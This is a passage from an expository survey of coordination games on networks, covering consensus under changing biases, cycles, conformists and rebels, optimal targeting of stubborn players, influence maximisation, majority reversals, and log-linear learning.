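The theorem leaves one situation partly open, in which a player is stubborn towards +1 when the bias is at its upper limit but not at its lower limit, and nobody is ever stubborn towards −1. The population still reaches a consensus. Consensus on +1 is permanent, but consensus on −1 lasts only as long as the biases stay low. So once a temporary strong bias has brought everyone to +1, they stay there even after the bias returns to its lower limit.

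### A path that works under every bias

With a constant bias, players reach an equilibrium through a series of upward moves followed by a series of downward moves. This approach may not work when the bias changes, because a player who moves up under one bias may want to move back under the next. The proof of the main theorem therefore uses a sequence of moves that the players want to make under every allowed bias.

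For any pattern of states, we can define a test bias that gives each player the allowed bias that most favours its current state, which is the lower limit for players in −1 and the upper limit for players in +1. Since the network is indecomposable for the range, every equilibrium under this test bias is a consensus. The upward moves followed by the downward moves lead to an equilibrium, so they end in a consensus.

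If the highest equilibrium the population can reach from this pattern is consensus on +1, the upward moves alone must have brought everyone there, because the later downward moves could not have added anyone to +1. If it is consensus on −1, it is also the lowest equilibrium the population can reach, so downward moves alone lead from the original pattern to −1. Either way, the population can reach consensus through moves in a single direction. Each player then moves at most once, so n players need at most n moves.

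The path works under every allowed bias. On an upward path, only players who started in −1 move, and they would do so even with their lowest biases. Any other allowed bias makes +1 at least as attractive to them. The same reasoning applies to downward paths.

In the five-player network, for example, let the biases of players 2 and 5 vary from 0 to 2, and let players 3 and 5 start in +1 and the others in −1. Player 2 has two neighbours in +1 and one in −1, so it moves up even if its bias is 0. Player 1 then follows player 2, and player 4 moves up because both of its neighbours are in +1. These three moves produce a consensus however the two biases change in the meantime.

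The players may revise in a different order, but if their clocks run at the same speed, each tick is equally likely to belong to any of the n players. The next ticks therefore follow the path with a probability of at least 1/nⁿ, from any pattern and at any time. The probability that the population has not reached a consensus after k rounds of n ticks is at most (1 − 1/nⁿ)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. This bound also holds if an opponent watches the players and adjusts the biases after every move, provided the opponent cannot foresee whose clock will tick next.

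This bound is far too weak to predict how long agreement takes. For seven players, it guarantees only a 1 in 823,543 chance in every seven ticks.

### Why a potential does not help

On networks with mutual links of equal weight, the game has a potential, which gives a simpler proof that players settle under a constant bias. Every move raises the potential, and the number of patterns is finite, so the moves must stop. Arditti and colleagues note that this argument does not apply to directed weighted networks.

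Suppose player i moves up, then player j, and then they move back down in the same order. The pattern is now the same as at the start, so the changes in a potential would add up to zero. But the changes in the movers' payoffs add up to 4(W_ji − W_ij), which is zero only if i and j influence each other equally. In the five-player network, player 2 influences player 1 but player 1 does not influence player 2, so no potential exists.

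Without a potential, improving moves can go on for ever if the players revise in an unlucky order. Suppose three players form a ring in which player 2 copies player 1, player 3 copies player 2, and player 1 copies player 3. Only player 1 starts in +1. If player 2 revises next, it moves to +1. If player 1 then revises, it moves to −1, because player 3 is in −1. Now only player 2 is in +1, and the +1 can keep moving round the ring in this way, with every move raising the mover's payoff. With random clocks, the probability that this continues for ever is zero, but the proof has to use the clocks and a suitable path instead of a rising potential.

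Even if all links are mutual, a change in the biases can lower the potential without any player moving, because the potential includes the sum of h_i x_i over all players. Supermodularity holds even when the biases change or influence is not mutual.

### One biased player among seven

The seven-player network described earlier, in which only player 1 has a bias, is indecomposable for every range of that bias. In any division, some player is the first in the sequence who is not in player 1's camp. If this is player 2, its only link goes to player 1's camp. If it is a later player, at least two of its three links go to earlier players, who are all in player 1's camp. This player has no bias, so in both cases it wants to leave its own camp.

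The population therefore always reaches a consensus, and player 1's range determines whether the consensus lasts.

| Range of player 1's bias | Can player 1 become stubborn? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 1 | no | permanent consensus on either state |
| 3.5 to 5 | always stubborn towards +1 | permanent consensus on +1 |
| −3.1 to 3.1 | in both directions | an outsider can force endless switching |
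| 0 to 4 | only towards +1, when the bias is above 3 | consensus on +1 is permanent, but consensus on −1 may not be |

Arditti and colleagues simulated the network with biases that varied within a range of each of the first three kinds. With a range from −2 to 1, all six simulated populations reached a lasting consensus within 500 time units, with each player revising once per time unit on average. With a range from −3.1 to 3.1, the populations kept fluctuating. Widening the range from 3 to 3.1 on each side is thus enough to remove the guarantee that consensus lasts and make endless switching possible.

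To force the switching, an outsider can alternate player 1's bias between 3.1 and −3.1, holding each value for the same fixed period. During a period at 3.1, player 1 moves to +1 at its first tick, player 2 follows at its next tick, and the change passes down the sequence. On average this takes at most seven time units. If the periods are much longer than that, nearly every period switches the whole population. If they are shorter, many end before everyone has switched. But each cycle still has at least some fixed positive chance of taking everyone to +1 and back to −1, so with probability one this happens infinitely often.

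### Cycles from simultaneous updating

Random errors can keep a population switching under a constant bias, and so can simultaneous updating, as the earlier examples of a line and a ring show. The smallest example is two players with a mutual link of weight 1, one in state +1 and the other in state −1. Each adopts the other's state in every period.

If the two players both have a bias of less than 1 towards +1, each still follows the other and the cycle continues. At a bias of exactly 1, the player in +1 faces a tie and stays, the other player switches to +1, and the cycle ends.

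When all links have equal weight in both directions, simultaneous updating cannot produce cycles longer than two steps. Haslegrave and Cannings (2016), in *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist*, credit this result to Goles and Olivos and, independently, to Poljak and Sůra. The result holds for any constant biases, including ones that differ between players. Each player therefore eventually either keeps one state or switches at every step, as Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012) describe in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*.

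The usual proof uses a quantity that never falls. Let x_i(t) be player i's state in period t. One such quantity compares the states in two successive periods:

E(t) = Σ_i Σ_j W_ij x_i(t) x_j(t−1) + Σ_i h_i (x_i(t) + x_i(t−1)).

Because W_ij = W_ji, the change from one period to the next is

E(t+1) − E(t) = Σ_i (x_i(t+1) − x_i(t−1)) (Σ_j W_ij x_j(t) + h_i).

The second bracket is the sum that determines player i's next state, so x_i(t+1) has the same sign as this bracket unless there is a tie. Player i therefore contributes a positive amount if x_i(t+1) differs from x_i(t−1), and nothing if they are equal. E can take only finitely many values, so it must stop rising, and from then on every player has the same state as two periods earlier.

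Ties need a separate argument, because a tied player can contribute zero while its state differs from two periods earlier. In *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks*, Kuhlman, Mortveit and colleagues (2011) provide one by extending the theorem to players who have one threshold for moving up and another for moving down, which includes players who keep their current state at a tie. They also give an English version of Goles and Olivos's French proof.

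The result depends on mutual influence. In the ring of three players who each copy the player before them, if all update simultaneously, a lone +1 moves one place each period, so the pattern repeats only after three periods. A longer ring of this kind has a longer cycle.

Populations reach their final pattern or two-step cycle fairly quickly. Adam and colleagues show that n players need at most a constant times n² steps. *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata* (2017) gives a more precise bound, due to Poljak and Turzík, for players who follow the majority and use their bias only to break ties. If the network has m links of weight 1 and s players with an even number of neighbours, the bound is m + (3s − n)/2 steps. For 1,000 players with four neighbours each, this is 3,000 steps. For the two linked players it is zero, and they do start in either a cycle or consensus.

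Revising one at a time removes these cycles only if players don't switch at ties. Kuhlman and colleagues study players who revise in the same order every round. Under the usual tie rule, with mutual links of weight 1, these players always settle. But if the players on a ring switch whenever their two neighbours disagree, a lone +1 can travel round the ring forever. On a ring of n players, the pattern repeats after n − 1 rounds.

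### Players who prefer to differ

Some people avoid a fashion because their friends follow it. Researchers call players who want to differ from their neighbours rebels, and players who want to match them conformists. One rebel and one conformist, as in the two-player game described earlier, never settle into fixed states. If they revise simultaneously, they cycle repeatedly through all four combinations of states.

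Under simultaneous updating, a single player of this kind can lengthen the cycles of a whole population. Haslegrave and Cannings consider networks in which everyone has a threshold except one nonconformist. If no two neighbours of the nonconformist are linked, the population ends in a cycle of one, two or four steps, whatever rule the nonconformist follows. If the nonconformist is a rebel, the only possible cycle lengths on any network are 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Without either restriction, cycles of any length are possible. These results assume that no player counts its own state among its neighbours' states.

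Rebel neighbours act on a conformist like a changing bias. If the rebels among player i's neighbours have a total weight of 2, their combined influence varies between −2 and 2 as they change their states. Whether the conformists can agree therefore depends on the same two conditions as before, namely how they divide into camps and whether outside influence can make any of them stubborn.

In *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games*, Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021) state that, in networks with mutual links and a common threshold r, an equilibrium with all conformists in +1 exists if the conformists form an r-cohesive group. An equilibrium with all conformists in −1 exists if the group is (1 − r)-cohesive. In either case, the conformists have no incentive to switch, whatever the rebels do. The rebels' game then has a potential, so they have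 an equilibrium among themselves.

Players may never reach an equilibrium of this kind, as Arditti and colleagues show with a ten-player network. One such network has two blocks of four conformists, with all the players in each block linked to each other. A ninth conformist is linked to one player in each block and to the tenth player, who is a rebel. There is no bias. If all nine conformists agree, the rebel takes the other state and nobody wants to change. But if one block starts in +1 and the other in −1, both blocks stay as they are. Their influences on the ninth player cancel out, so it copies the rebel, who then switches to differ from it, and the two never settle.

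The conformists can reach agreement from every starting pattern if they are also indecomposable, meaning that in any division of the conformists into two camps, at least one conformist wants to leave its camp even if all its rebel neighbours take that camp's side. For r = 1/2, this is the condition for a range of biases, with the rebels' total weight as the limit in each direction. Cohesion means that the rebels' influence can never make a conformist stubborn. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In a triangle of two conformists and one rebel, the conformists are not indecomposable, yet the population can still reach an equilibrium from every start.

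### Conformists, rebels and stubborn players together

In *Network games with heterogeneous players*, Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026) add stubborn players to the mixture. They prove that any game with two options and mutual links, in which each player has its own payoffs from meeting a neighbour, is equivalent to a game with only conformists, rebels and stubborn players. The conversion gives players with unusual thresholds extra stubborn neighbours, just as a stubborn neighbour can replace a bias. Results for the three types therefore cover a wide range of preferences.

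An equilibrium exists if any one of three conditions holds:

- no conformist has a link to a rebel;
- each conformist has at least half of its neighbours among other conformists and players who are stubborn towards one particular state, the same for all conformists;
- the rebels can divide into a +1 group and a −1 group so that each rebel has at least half of its neighbours among the rebels in the opposite group and the players stubborn towards the opposite state.

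The third condition works like the second with the roles reversed. Each rebel differs from enough other rebels to keep its action whatever the conformists do, and the conformists then settle among themselves.

A small group of players can rule out an equilibrium for the entire population. Suppose a conformist's only neighbour is a rebel, and the rebel's other two neighbours are stubborn players, one fixed at +1 and the other at −1. The stubborn players cancel out, so the rebel wants to choose the opposite of the conformist's action, while the conformist wants to match the rebel's. No other player influences these two, so they never both settle.

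Cao and colleagues use this structure to show that large random networks almost never have an equilibrium if the average number of neighbours stays fixed as the network grows and all types occur at random positions. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (Pei, Cao and Zhang, 2026) extends the result to more than two options and to a broad class of random networks.

The network size required depends heavily on how many neighbours players have. Suppose conformists, rebels and the two kinds of stubborn players are equally common. The four-player structure then occurs about once per 12,000 players if they have four neighbours on average, and about once per five trillion if they have sixteen. Other structures can also prevent an equilibrium, and in simulations with three options, Pei and colleagues found equilibria less often as networks grew from 100 to 1,500 players. But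 they searched by letting players revise their choices from ten random starts, so they may have missed some equilibria.

Suppose a complete network has c conformists and r rebels, with c at least one, and let d be the difference between the numbers of players stubborn towards each of the two options. Pei and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists exactly when c + d is greater than r or the total number of players is odd. In the first case, the conformists can join the larger stubborn group and remain in the majority even if all rebels oppose them. In the second case, the rebels can make the two sides differ by one player, and nobody then gains by moving.

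One conformist and one rebel meet neither requirement. Adding a player stubborn towards +1 creates an equilibrium in which the conformist chooses +1 and the rebel chooses −1. Adding a second stubborn player, this one towards −1, removes that equilibrium. Stubborn players can therefore end the switching or keep it going, depending on whether they are all on the same side.

In a network where conformists have links only to rebels, and rebels only to conformists, an equilibrium can exist only if every player has an even number of neighbours and faces a tie. In an equilibrium, each conformist matches at least half of its neighbours, so at least half of all links join players in the same state. Each rebel matches at most half of its neighbours, so at most half of all links do. The share is therefore exactly half, which requires every player to match exactly half of its neighbours.

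When a network has no equilibrium, the oscillation may involve only a few players. In a network of 100,000 players, one conformist and one rebel may keep switching states in response to each other forever while everyone else stays put. To find out when large parts of the population oscillate together, Cao and colleagues approximate the process with equations for the shares of conformists and rebels in each state. The equations assume that each player has the average mix of neighbours for its type.

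In this approximation, lasting cycles require many links between conformists and rebels. If K_CC is the number of links among conformists, K_RR the number among rebels and K_CR the number between the two types, cycles can occur only if

K_CR > 2√(K_CC K_RR).

With 900 links among conformists and 400 among rebels, for example, the threshold is 1,200 links between the types. Below it, the equations have stable outcomes in which all conformists agree. Above it, the result also depends on which type has the larger proportion of its links within its own type. If the equations have a balance point at which both types are divided between the two states, the shares cycle around that point when conformists have the larger proportion and can settle there when rebels do.

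Cao and colleagues compared the equations with simulations of 1,000 players who had sixteen neighbours on average. The simulated populations mostly followed the predicted paths, including the cycles. The errors were largest near the conditions where the predicted behaviour changes, and they grew as the players' thresholds became more varied.

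## Which players must be stubborn to move the rest

In a population where everyone wants to match their neighbours, consensus on −1 can last for ever even if all players would be better off with consensus on +1. An outsider can try to break it by persuading some players to adopt +1 permanently, for example by giving them a new product for free. The number of players the outsider needs depends on the network and on which ones it chooses.

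### Sufficient control sets

Como, Durand and Fagnani (2021), in *Optimal targeting in super-modular games*, call a group of players a sufficient control set if holding its members at +1 lets all the others switch from −1 to +1 one at a time, without any player lowering their own payoff by switching. (They write the two states as 0 and 1.) A sufficient control set is optimal if no smaller one exists. The size of an optimal set measures how well consensus on −1 withstands outside interference.

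Such a series could include players who move up, go back down and move up again. Como and colleagues prove that the moves back down are unnecessary. Given any series that works, the players can instead move to +1 in the order in which they first did so, and stay there. When a player's turn comes, everyone who was in +1 at that point of the original series is in +1 now, and perhaps others too. Additional neighbours in +1 never make +1 less attractive, so the player is still willing to move.

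The cascade test described earlier can therefore check whether any particular group is a sufficient control set. The group's members are the stubborn players, and tied players now move up too. With 100 players, ten of them stubborn, the test takes at most 4,095 payoff comparisons. A sufficient control set remains sufficient when more members are added.

If the test stops early, the players still at −1 form a cohesive group. With a common threshold r, more than a fraction 1 − r of each member's neighbours are also in the group.

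The share must be more than 1 − r because Como and colleagues let tied players switch. Under the rule used so far, tied players stay put, so a share of exactly 1 − r is enough to resist. When there is no other bias and every link has weight 1, letting tied players switch has the same effect here as giving everyone a small bias towards +1, such as 0.5.

### A ring and a complete network

Suppose 100 players form a ring, all starting in −1 with a bias of 0.5 towards +1. Holding one player in +1 is enough to move the rest. Each of its neighbours then has one neighbour in each state, so the bias moves them to +1, and the change spreads round the ring. If the same 100 players are all linked to each other, holding 49 in +1 moves nobody, because every other player still sees 50 players in −1. Holding 50 moves everyone else.

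If there is no bias and tied players don't switch, the difference disappears. Two adjacent players on the ring who are both in −1 keep each other there, so the outsider has to hold at least one player in every adjacent pair.

| Smallest sufficient set among 100 players | Ring | Complete network |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.5 towards +1, or tied players may switch | 1 | 50 |
| No bias, and tied players stay put | 50 | 50 |

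A bias far too weak to move anyone by itself can thus reduce the number of stubborn players needed from 50 to one, but only on some networks. Without a bias, 50 is also the most that any network of 100 players needs if its links are mutual and have equal weight. Out and Zehmakan (2021), in *Majority Vote in Social Networks*, cite a 2018 proof that about half of the players are always enough if the outsider chooses them well.

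Grids resemble the ring. On a square grid of 100 by 100 players with the same small bias, making the 100 players on a corner-to-corner diagonal stubborn (1% of the population) is enough to move the rest. Each player next to the diagonal has at least half of its neighbours on it, so it switches, and the change then spreads outward on both sides.

Como and colleagues prove that when thresholds differ on a complete network, it is optimal for the outsider to hold the players with the highest thresholds. Suppose eleven players are all linked to each other. One joins +1 without waiting for anybody, two need two others in +1, and the remaining eight need three, four and so on up to ten, respectively. If the outsider holds nobody, only the first player moves. Holding that player achieves nothing, since it would have moved anyway. Holding the player who needs ten others starts a cascade that reaches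 everyone.

Como and colleagues also give a formula for how many players to hold fixed. It multiplies the number of players, n, by the largest amount by which any level z exceeds the share of players with thresholds up to z, then rounds up. The result can be one too high, as it is for these eleven players, where 1.2 rounds up to two although one is enough.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

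Testing one group is quick, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten players from 100. Como and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network has a sufficient control set of at most a given size is NP-complete, like the satisfactory partition problem described earlier.

The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The goal of the puzzle is to determine whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z", can each be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true part. The network has two linked players for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". Each clause also has a player, whose four neighbours are the players for its three parts and one central player. Tied players may switch, so a clause player moves to +1 once two of its four neighbours are at +1.

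When the outsider holds the central player and one player from each variable's pair, a clause player moves at the start only if the outsider has chosen one of its three parts. Further players with only one link each ensure that no other set of the same size does better. With v variables, a sufficient set of v + 1 players therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding the smallest sets would solve every such puzzle.

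### Searching backwards

As a practical alternative, Como and colleagues propose a random search that starts with every player in +1 and removes players from the set. At each step it picks a player at random and checks whether that player would be willing to be in +1, given the current states of the others:

- a player who is unwilling keeps its current state;
- a willing player in +1 moves to −1, because it would return without being held;
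- a willing player in −1 moves to +1 with a small probability ε.

The players in +1 form a sufficient control set at every step. The third rule lets the search escape dead ends. On a ring of four players, for example, the search may remove players 2 and 4. Players 1 and 3 are then unwilling because both their neighbours are in −1. Without the third rule, the search would end with these two players, although one is enough.

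In the long run, the search visits each sufficient set of s players with probability proportional to εˢ. With ε = 0.3, it visits a given sufficient set of ten players 0.3 times as often as a given sufficient set of nine. As ε approaches zero, the search spends nearly all its time on the smallest sufficient sets. The theorem gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

Como and colleagues tried the search on random networks of up to 70 players, with ε = 0.3 and 100n² steps. On the smallest networks they also checked every possible set, which confirmed that the search worked well. When they instead held the same number of players but chose those with the most neighbours, only about 30% of the population on the larger networks ended in +1. However, players in these random networks have similar numbers of neighbours, so we can learn little from this comparison about networks with large hubs.

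Two later papers apply the idea to the model by Ye and colleagues in which opinions and actions develop together. *Controlling a Social Network of Individuals with Coevolving Actions and Opinions* (2025) proves that an outsider who can fix a person's action and opinion should always fix both or neither. It also shows that a group chosen to work from the least favourable starting state works from every other, although a smaller group might be enough from a better start. *On a Closed-Loop Controller for the Coevolutionary Model of Actions and Opinions* (2026) gives a way to test a proposed group in at most n steps, and a heuristic for finding a small group that works.

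### A fixed budget and random thresholds

An advertiser may be able to afford only k players and want as many others as possible to follow. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, call this problem influence maximisation. In their basic model, players who adopt +1 never switch back. Each player's threshold is random, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, because the advertiser doesn't know the true values.

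Finding the best k players is NP-hard, but a simple greedy method gives an approximate solution. It adds one player at a time, each time choosing the player who most increases the expected final number in +1, until it has k players. Kempe and colleagues prove that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result, apart from a small error because the advertiser has to estimate the expected numbers by simulation.

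The guarantee depends on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which a player adds no more to a large group than to a smaller group contained in it. With random thresholds, the probability that a player moves equals the weighted share of its neighbours in +1, so each additional neighbour in +1 raises that probability. In the journal version of their paper, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) describe an equivalent process that shows why the returns diminish. Each player picks at most one neighbour in advance, with a probability equal to the weight of the link, and follows only that neighbour. The players who end in +1 are those connected to the chosen group by a chain of such picks. A newly chosen player adds only the players whom the group does not already reach, and a larger group leaves fewer of them.

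Adding all k players in the best group would close the gap between the current result and the best one. With diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original. This is always below 1/e, or about 37%, so the greedy choices close at least 63% of the original gap.

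When thresholds are fixed, the first few neighbours in +1 may have no effect. Suppose players A and B both influence the same 100 followers, who have no bias and no other neighbours. Player C influences only player D, and nobody influences A, B or C. The advertiser can afford two players. A follower who sees only A or only B in +1 faces a tie and does not switch, so choosing A first adds only A, while choosing C first adds C and D. The greedy method therefore picks C, then any other player except D, and ends with three players in +1, whereas choosing A and B would have led to 102.

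With random thresholds, A alone would persuade half of the followers on average, for an expected total of 51. The greedy method would therefore choose A first and B second, which is the best choice.

Other fast methods do no better in the worst case. Kempe and colleagues state that if every threshold is fixed at a value such as 1/2, no fast method can guarantee any useful share of the best result, unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems. *How to Influence People with Partial Incentives* (2014) proves that, with arbitrary fixed thresholds and n players, guaranteeing a result within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best is NP-hard for any ε above zero. Choosing any single player already guarantees a factor of n, because that player counts as one and the best result cannot exceed n.

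The random model avoids this because of the order of events. As *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (2012) points out, Kempe and colleagues draw the thresholds after the advertiser has chosen the players and measure success by the average. In the coordination game, this amounts to drawing each player's bias uniformly between −w_i and w_i. The guarantee therefore suits an advertiser facing a population whose leanings are unknown and vary widely, but it does not cover one in which everyone is known to follow the majority.

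Several papers have moved the boundary between the easy and the hard cases:

- Mossel and Roch, in *On the Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*, prove a conjecture of Kempe and colleagues. If each player's own response to its neighbours has diminishing returns, so does the total spread.
- *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization* (2017) shows that the problem stays hard on random networks made up of nested communities. Diminishing returns come back if a single successful influence is enough to move anyone.
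- Chan (2015), in *Influence Maximization under The Non-progressive Linear Threshold Model*, lets players return to −1. Diminishing returns then fail in general, but if influence never runs in a circle, a randomised method still achieves 63%.

Kempe and colleagues also tested the greedy method on large networks of scientific collaborators. It clearly did better than choosing the players with the most neighbours or those closest to everyone else.

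### Players attached to their own opinion

So far the outsider has chosen who favours +1. In many populations, people already have their own opinions and give them some weight when choosing how to act in public. Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Oren (2013), in *On Discrete Preferences and Coordination*, model this as a discrete preference game. With two states, a player incurs a penalty of α if its state differs from the one it prefers, plus 1 − α for each neighbour whose state differs from its own. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how attached players are to their own opinions.

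A player gives up its preferred state only if neighbours in the other state outnumber those in the preferred state by more than α/(1 − α). The game is therefore a coordination game in which each player has a bias of α/(1 − α) towards its preferred state. The bias is 1 at α = 1/2 and 3 at α = 3/4. Below α = 1/2, the bias is less than 1, so it affects a player's choice only when its neighbours are evenly split between the two states.

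Chierichetti and colleagues ask how much higher the players' total cost can be at an equilibrium than at its minimum. If α is at most 1/2, some equilibrium always achieves the minimum, and for any α the best equilibrium has at most twice the minimum total cost. The worst equilibrium can have a far higher total cost, because everyone may follow a convention that nobody prefers.

A single dissenter can even keep such a convention in place when all the other players could switch together. Suppose every player is linked to every other, all but one prefer +1, and α is less than 1/2. When everyone chooses −1, each player who prefers +1 has a penalty of α. If these players all switched to +1 together, each would instead have a larger penalty of 1 − α for the link to the dissenter. The dissenter has no reason to join them, since everyone already chooses −1, which it prefers.

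### How a minority becomes the majority

If people start by expressing their own opinions and then adjust to their neighbours, the final majority may differ from the original one. In *Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks*, Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues (2014) study this for players who revise one at a time, adopting the majority opinion among their neighbours and keeping their current opinion at a tie. They ask which networks allow more than half of the players to start at −1 but at most half to end there, so an even split at the end counts as a reversal.

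They prove that such a pattern exists on every network except the following:

- networks with no links;
- complete networks with an odd number of players;
- networks with an even number of players in which everyone has links to all others or all but one;
- networks with an even number of players in which all but one form a complete network and the last has at most two links;
- networks with an even number of players n in which all but one have exactly n − 2 links but do not form a complete network, and the last has at most four links.

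When the number of players is odd, the main idea of the proof is to divide them into two nearly equal parts with as few links between them as possible. Each player in the larger part then has at least half of its neighbours there, since otherwise moving it to the other part would leave fewer links between the two. All players in the larger part start in +1 except one, chosen so that most of its neighbours are in that part. The players in +1 are therefore a minority by one. The remaining player soon switches to +1 like most of its neighbours, and the whole larger part then stays in +1 whatever the other players do.

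The eleven-player network described earlier shows this. Groups A and B have five players each, and the eleventh player is linked only to one member of A. The eleventh player and four members of A start in +1. The fifth member of A, who has no links outside A, starts in −1 with all of B, which gives −1 a majority of six to five. This fifth member has four neighbours in +1 and switches. Nobody else ever wants to move, so +1 ends with six players and −1 with five.

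Auletta and colleagues also give a fast way to find such a pattern. After at most two well-chosen moves, the reversal is inevitable, whatever order the players move in afterwards. But the method always starts from a minority just short of half. Deciding whether a network allows a reversal by a minority of less than about a quarter is NP-hard.

If the starting pattern is known, the question is easy to answer. As described earlier, making all upward moves before any downward ones leads to the highest equilibrium the population can reach, so if this order doesn't produce a reversal, no other order can.

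On some networks, a tiny minority can bring everyone else to its state. Auletta and colleagues mention the star, in which one central player is everyone else's only neighbour. Suppose the centre starts in +1 and 100 others start in −1. Each of the others switches to +1 if it revises while the centre is still in +1. Once 50 have switched, the centre has a tie among its neighbours and stays in +1. If players revise at random times, all at the same average rate, everyone ends in +1 unless the centre is among the first 50 players to revise. The probability of consensus on +1 is therefore 51/101, slightly more than one half.

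### The swing player

Because people differ in how firmly they hold their opinions, Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues (2016), in *Discrete Preference Games in Heterogeneous Social Networks*, give each player its own α. They consider networks with an odd number of players. Let *a* be a player's bias, α/(1 − α), rounded down to a whole number. They call the player stubborn if it has at most *a* neighbours or is connected to all but at most *a* of the other players.

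This definition is broader than the one used so far, because it also covers players linked to nearly everyone. Such a player can give up its opinion if enough neighbours disagree, but not while that opinion is in the majority, because too many of its neighbours then agree with it. In a population of 101 with α = 3/4 for everyone, a is 3, so the definition covers players with at most three or at least 97 neighbours.

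The majority is safe if all players are stubborn in this sense. Auletta and colleagues prove that if even one player is not, there is some starting pattern from which a single swing player can reverse the majority. This player's best response at the start is to leave the majority, and after its move no player in the new majority ever wants to go back. An outsider would only have to ensure that the swing player revises first.

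The starting majority in this theorem is as small as possible, with (n + 1)/2 players against (n − 1)/2, so the swing player's own move reverses it. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone else will follow. For larger majorities, Auletta and colleagues show that there is probably no simple test for whether a network allows a reversal. When players differ in how attached they are to their opinions, the problem is NP-hard for any fixed upper limit on the minority's size between about 7% and just under 50% of the population.

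### How often reversals happen

The theorems on reversals concern the worst case over all starting patterns. The eleven-player network has 1,024 starting patterns with a majority in −1, and the theorem guarantees only that at least one of them can lead to a reversal. The theorem does not give the probability that the network starts in such a pattern or that the players revise in a suitable order.

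Random starting states can lead to the opposite outcome. Auletta and colleagues cite proofs for expanders, networks in which every group of up to half the players has many links to the rest. If the starting states are random but favour one side, the players are very likely to reach consensus on the initial majority's state. These networks still have some starting pattern from which the majority loses.

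Out and Zehmakan simulated the spread of opinions on the friend and foe links of 82,168 users of Slashdot, a technology news site. Opinions were random at the start, and all users revised theirs at the same time. Even an initial majority well above half did not always win over everyone. When Out and Zehmakan added about 14 random links per user, doubling the average, a small initial majority was enough for consensus.

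### Protecting a majority from a small elite

An elite with many links is a more realistic danger than a perfectly arranged minority. Out and Zehmakan examined a network of 63,731 Facebook users in New Orleans, who had 26 friends on average. The elite, the users with the most friends, started in +1 and everyone else in −1. Its members could switch to −1, but each counted as much as 16 ordinary friends. An elite of 0.4%, or about 255 people, was enough to bring more than half of the users to +1.

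This success of well-connected players is compatible with the poor results that Como and colleagues found for them. The Facebook network has real hubs, and the elite had extra influence and needed to win over only half of the population.

Out and Zehmakan tested two ways of protecting the majority. In the first, everyone gains new friends at random, few of whom belong to the elite. In the second, people switch only if a very large share of their friends, weighted by influence, are in the other state. This kind of stubbornness favours whichever state a person is currently in.

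| Facebook network, elite members count 16 times | Smallest winning elite |
|---|---|
| No protection | 0.4% |
| Random friends added | 10% |
| Greater reluctance to switch | 33% |

Both measures were extreme in this test. The first gave each user about 820 random friends, more than thirty times the original average. The second required about 97% of a user's friends, weighted by influence, to disagree before the user switched.

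Theorems support both adding random links and making people more stubborn. Adding enough random links to any network prevents an elite of 5% from winning if its members count at most ten times as much as others, though the proof uses a number of links that is a large multiple of the original average. How stubborn people must be depends on the share of their friends who belong to the elite. If elite members make up at most a tenth of anyone's friends and count 16 times as much as others, they have at most 64% of the influence on any person. Nobody outside the elite then switches if everyone there needs more than 64% to do so.

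This reluctance to switch also makes agreement harder to reach. Out and Zehmakan prove that on large, dense random networks where people switch only if at least 70% of their neighbours disagree, both states almost certainly survive if between 30% and 70% of people start in +1.

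## The long run when players sometimes make mistakes

Players sometimes choose the state with the lower payoff, because they experiment or misjudge what their neighbours are doing. If every player occasionally does this, no equilibrium is permanent, because a long enough run of mistakes can take the population from any pattern to any other. We can still ask where the population spends nearly all its time. The answer is often a single consensus, even where the theorems that assume no mistakes allow two.

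### Log-linear learning

In log-linear learning, players revise one at a time, as before. A player whose neighbours and bias add up to S = Σ_j W_ij x_j + h_i chooses +1 with probability

1/(1 + e^(−2βS)).

The extra payoff from choosing +1 is 2S, and β measures how closely players follow their payoffs. At β = 0 they choose either action with equal probability. As β grows they approach the threshold rule, except that a tied player still chooses at random instead of keeping their current action. *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (Blume, 1993) brought this noisy rule into game theory from physics, where it describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet align.

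Mistakes that lower a player's payoff a lot are much rarer than those that lower it a little. Suppose a player has a bias of 0.5 towards +1 and four neighbours, all choosing −1. Choosing +1 would lower this player's payoff by 7. The player makes this mistake in about 3% of its revisions if β is 0.5, in 0.09% if β is 1, and in fewer than one in a million if β is 2. If its neighbours are evenly split, the mistake is to choose −1, which lowers its payoff by only 1, and at β = 1 the player makes it 27% of the time.

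### Potential and stochastic stability

When every link has equal weight in both directions, the long-run share of time that the population spends in a pattern x is proportional to e^(βΦ(x)), where Φ(x) is the potential described earlier. To see why, take two patterns that differ only in the state of player i, and let D be the potential with player i in +1 minus the potential with player i in −1. D is also player i's extra payoff from +1, so when revising, player i is e^(βD) times as likely to choose +1 as −1. If the population spends e^(βD) times as long in the pattern with player i in +1, moves in the two directions are equally frequent and the shares stay constant.

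A pattern is stochastically stable if the share of time the process spends in it does not shrink to zero as β grows and mistakes become rare. Young (2000), in *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks*, traces the term to his 1990 work with Dean Foster. Under log-linear learning on a network with mutual links, the stochastically stable patterns are those with the highest potential.

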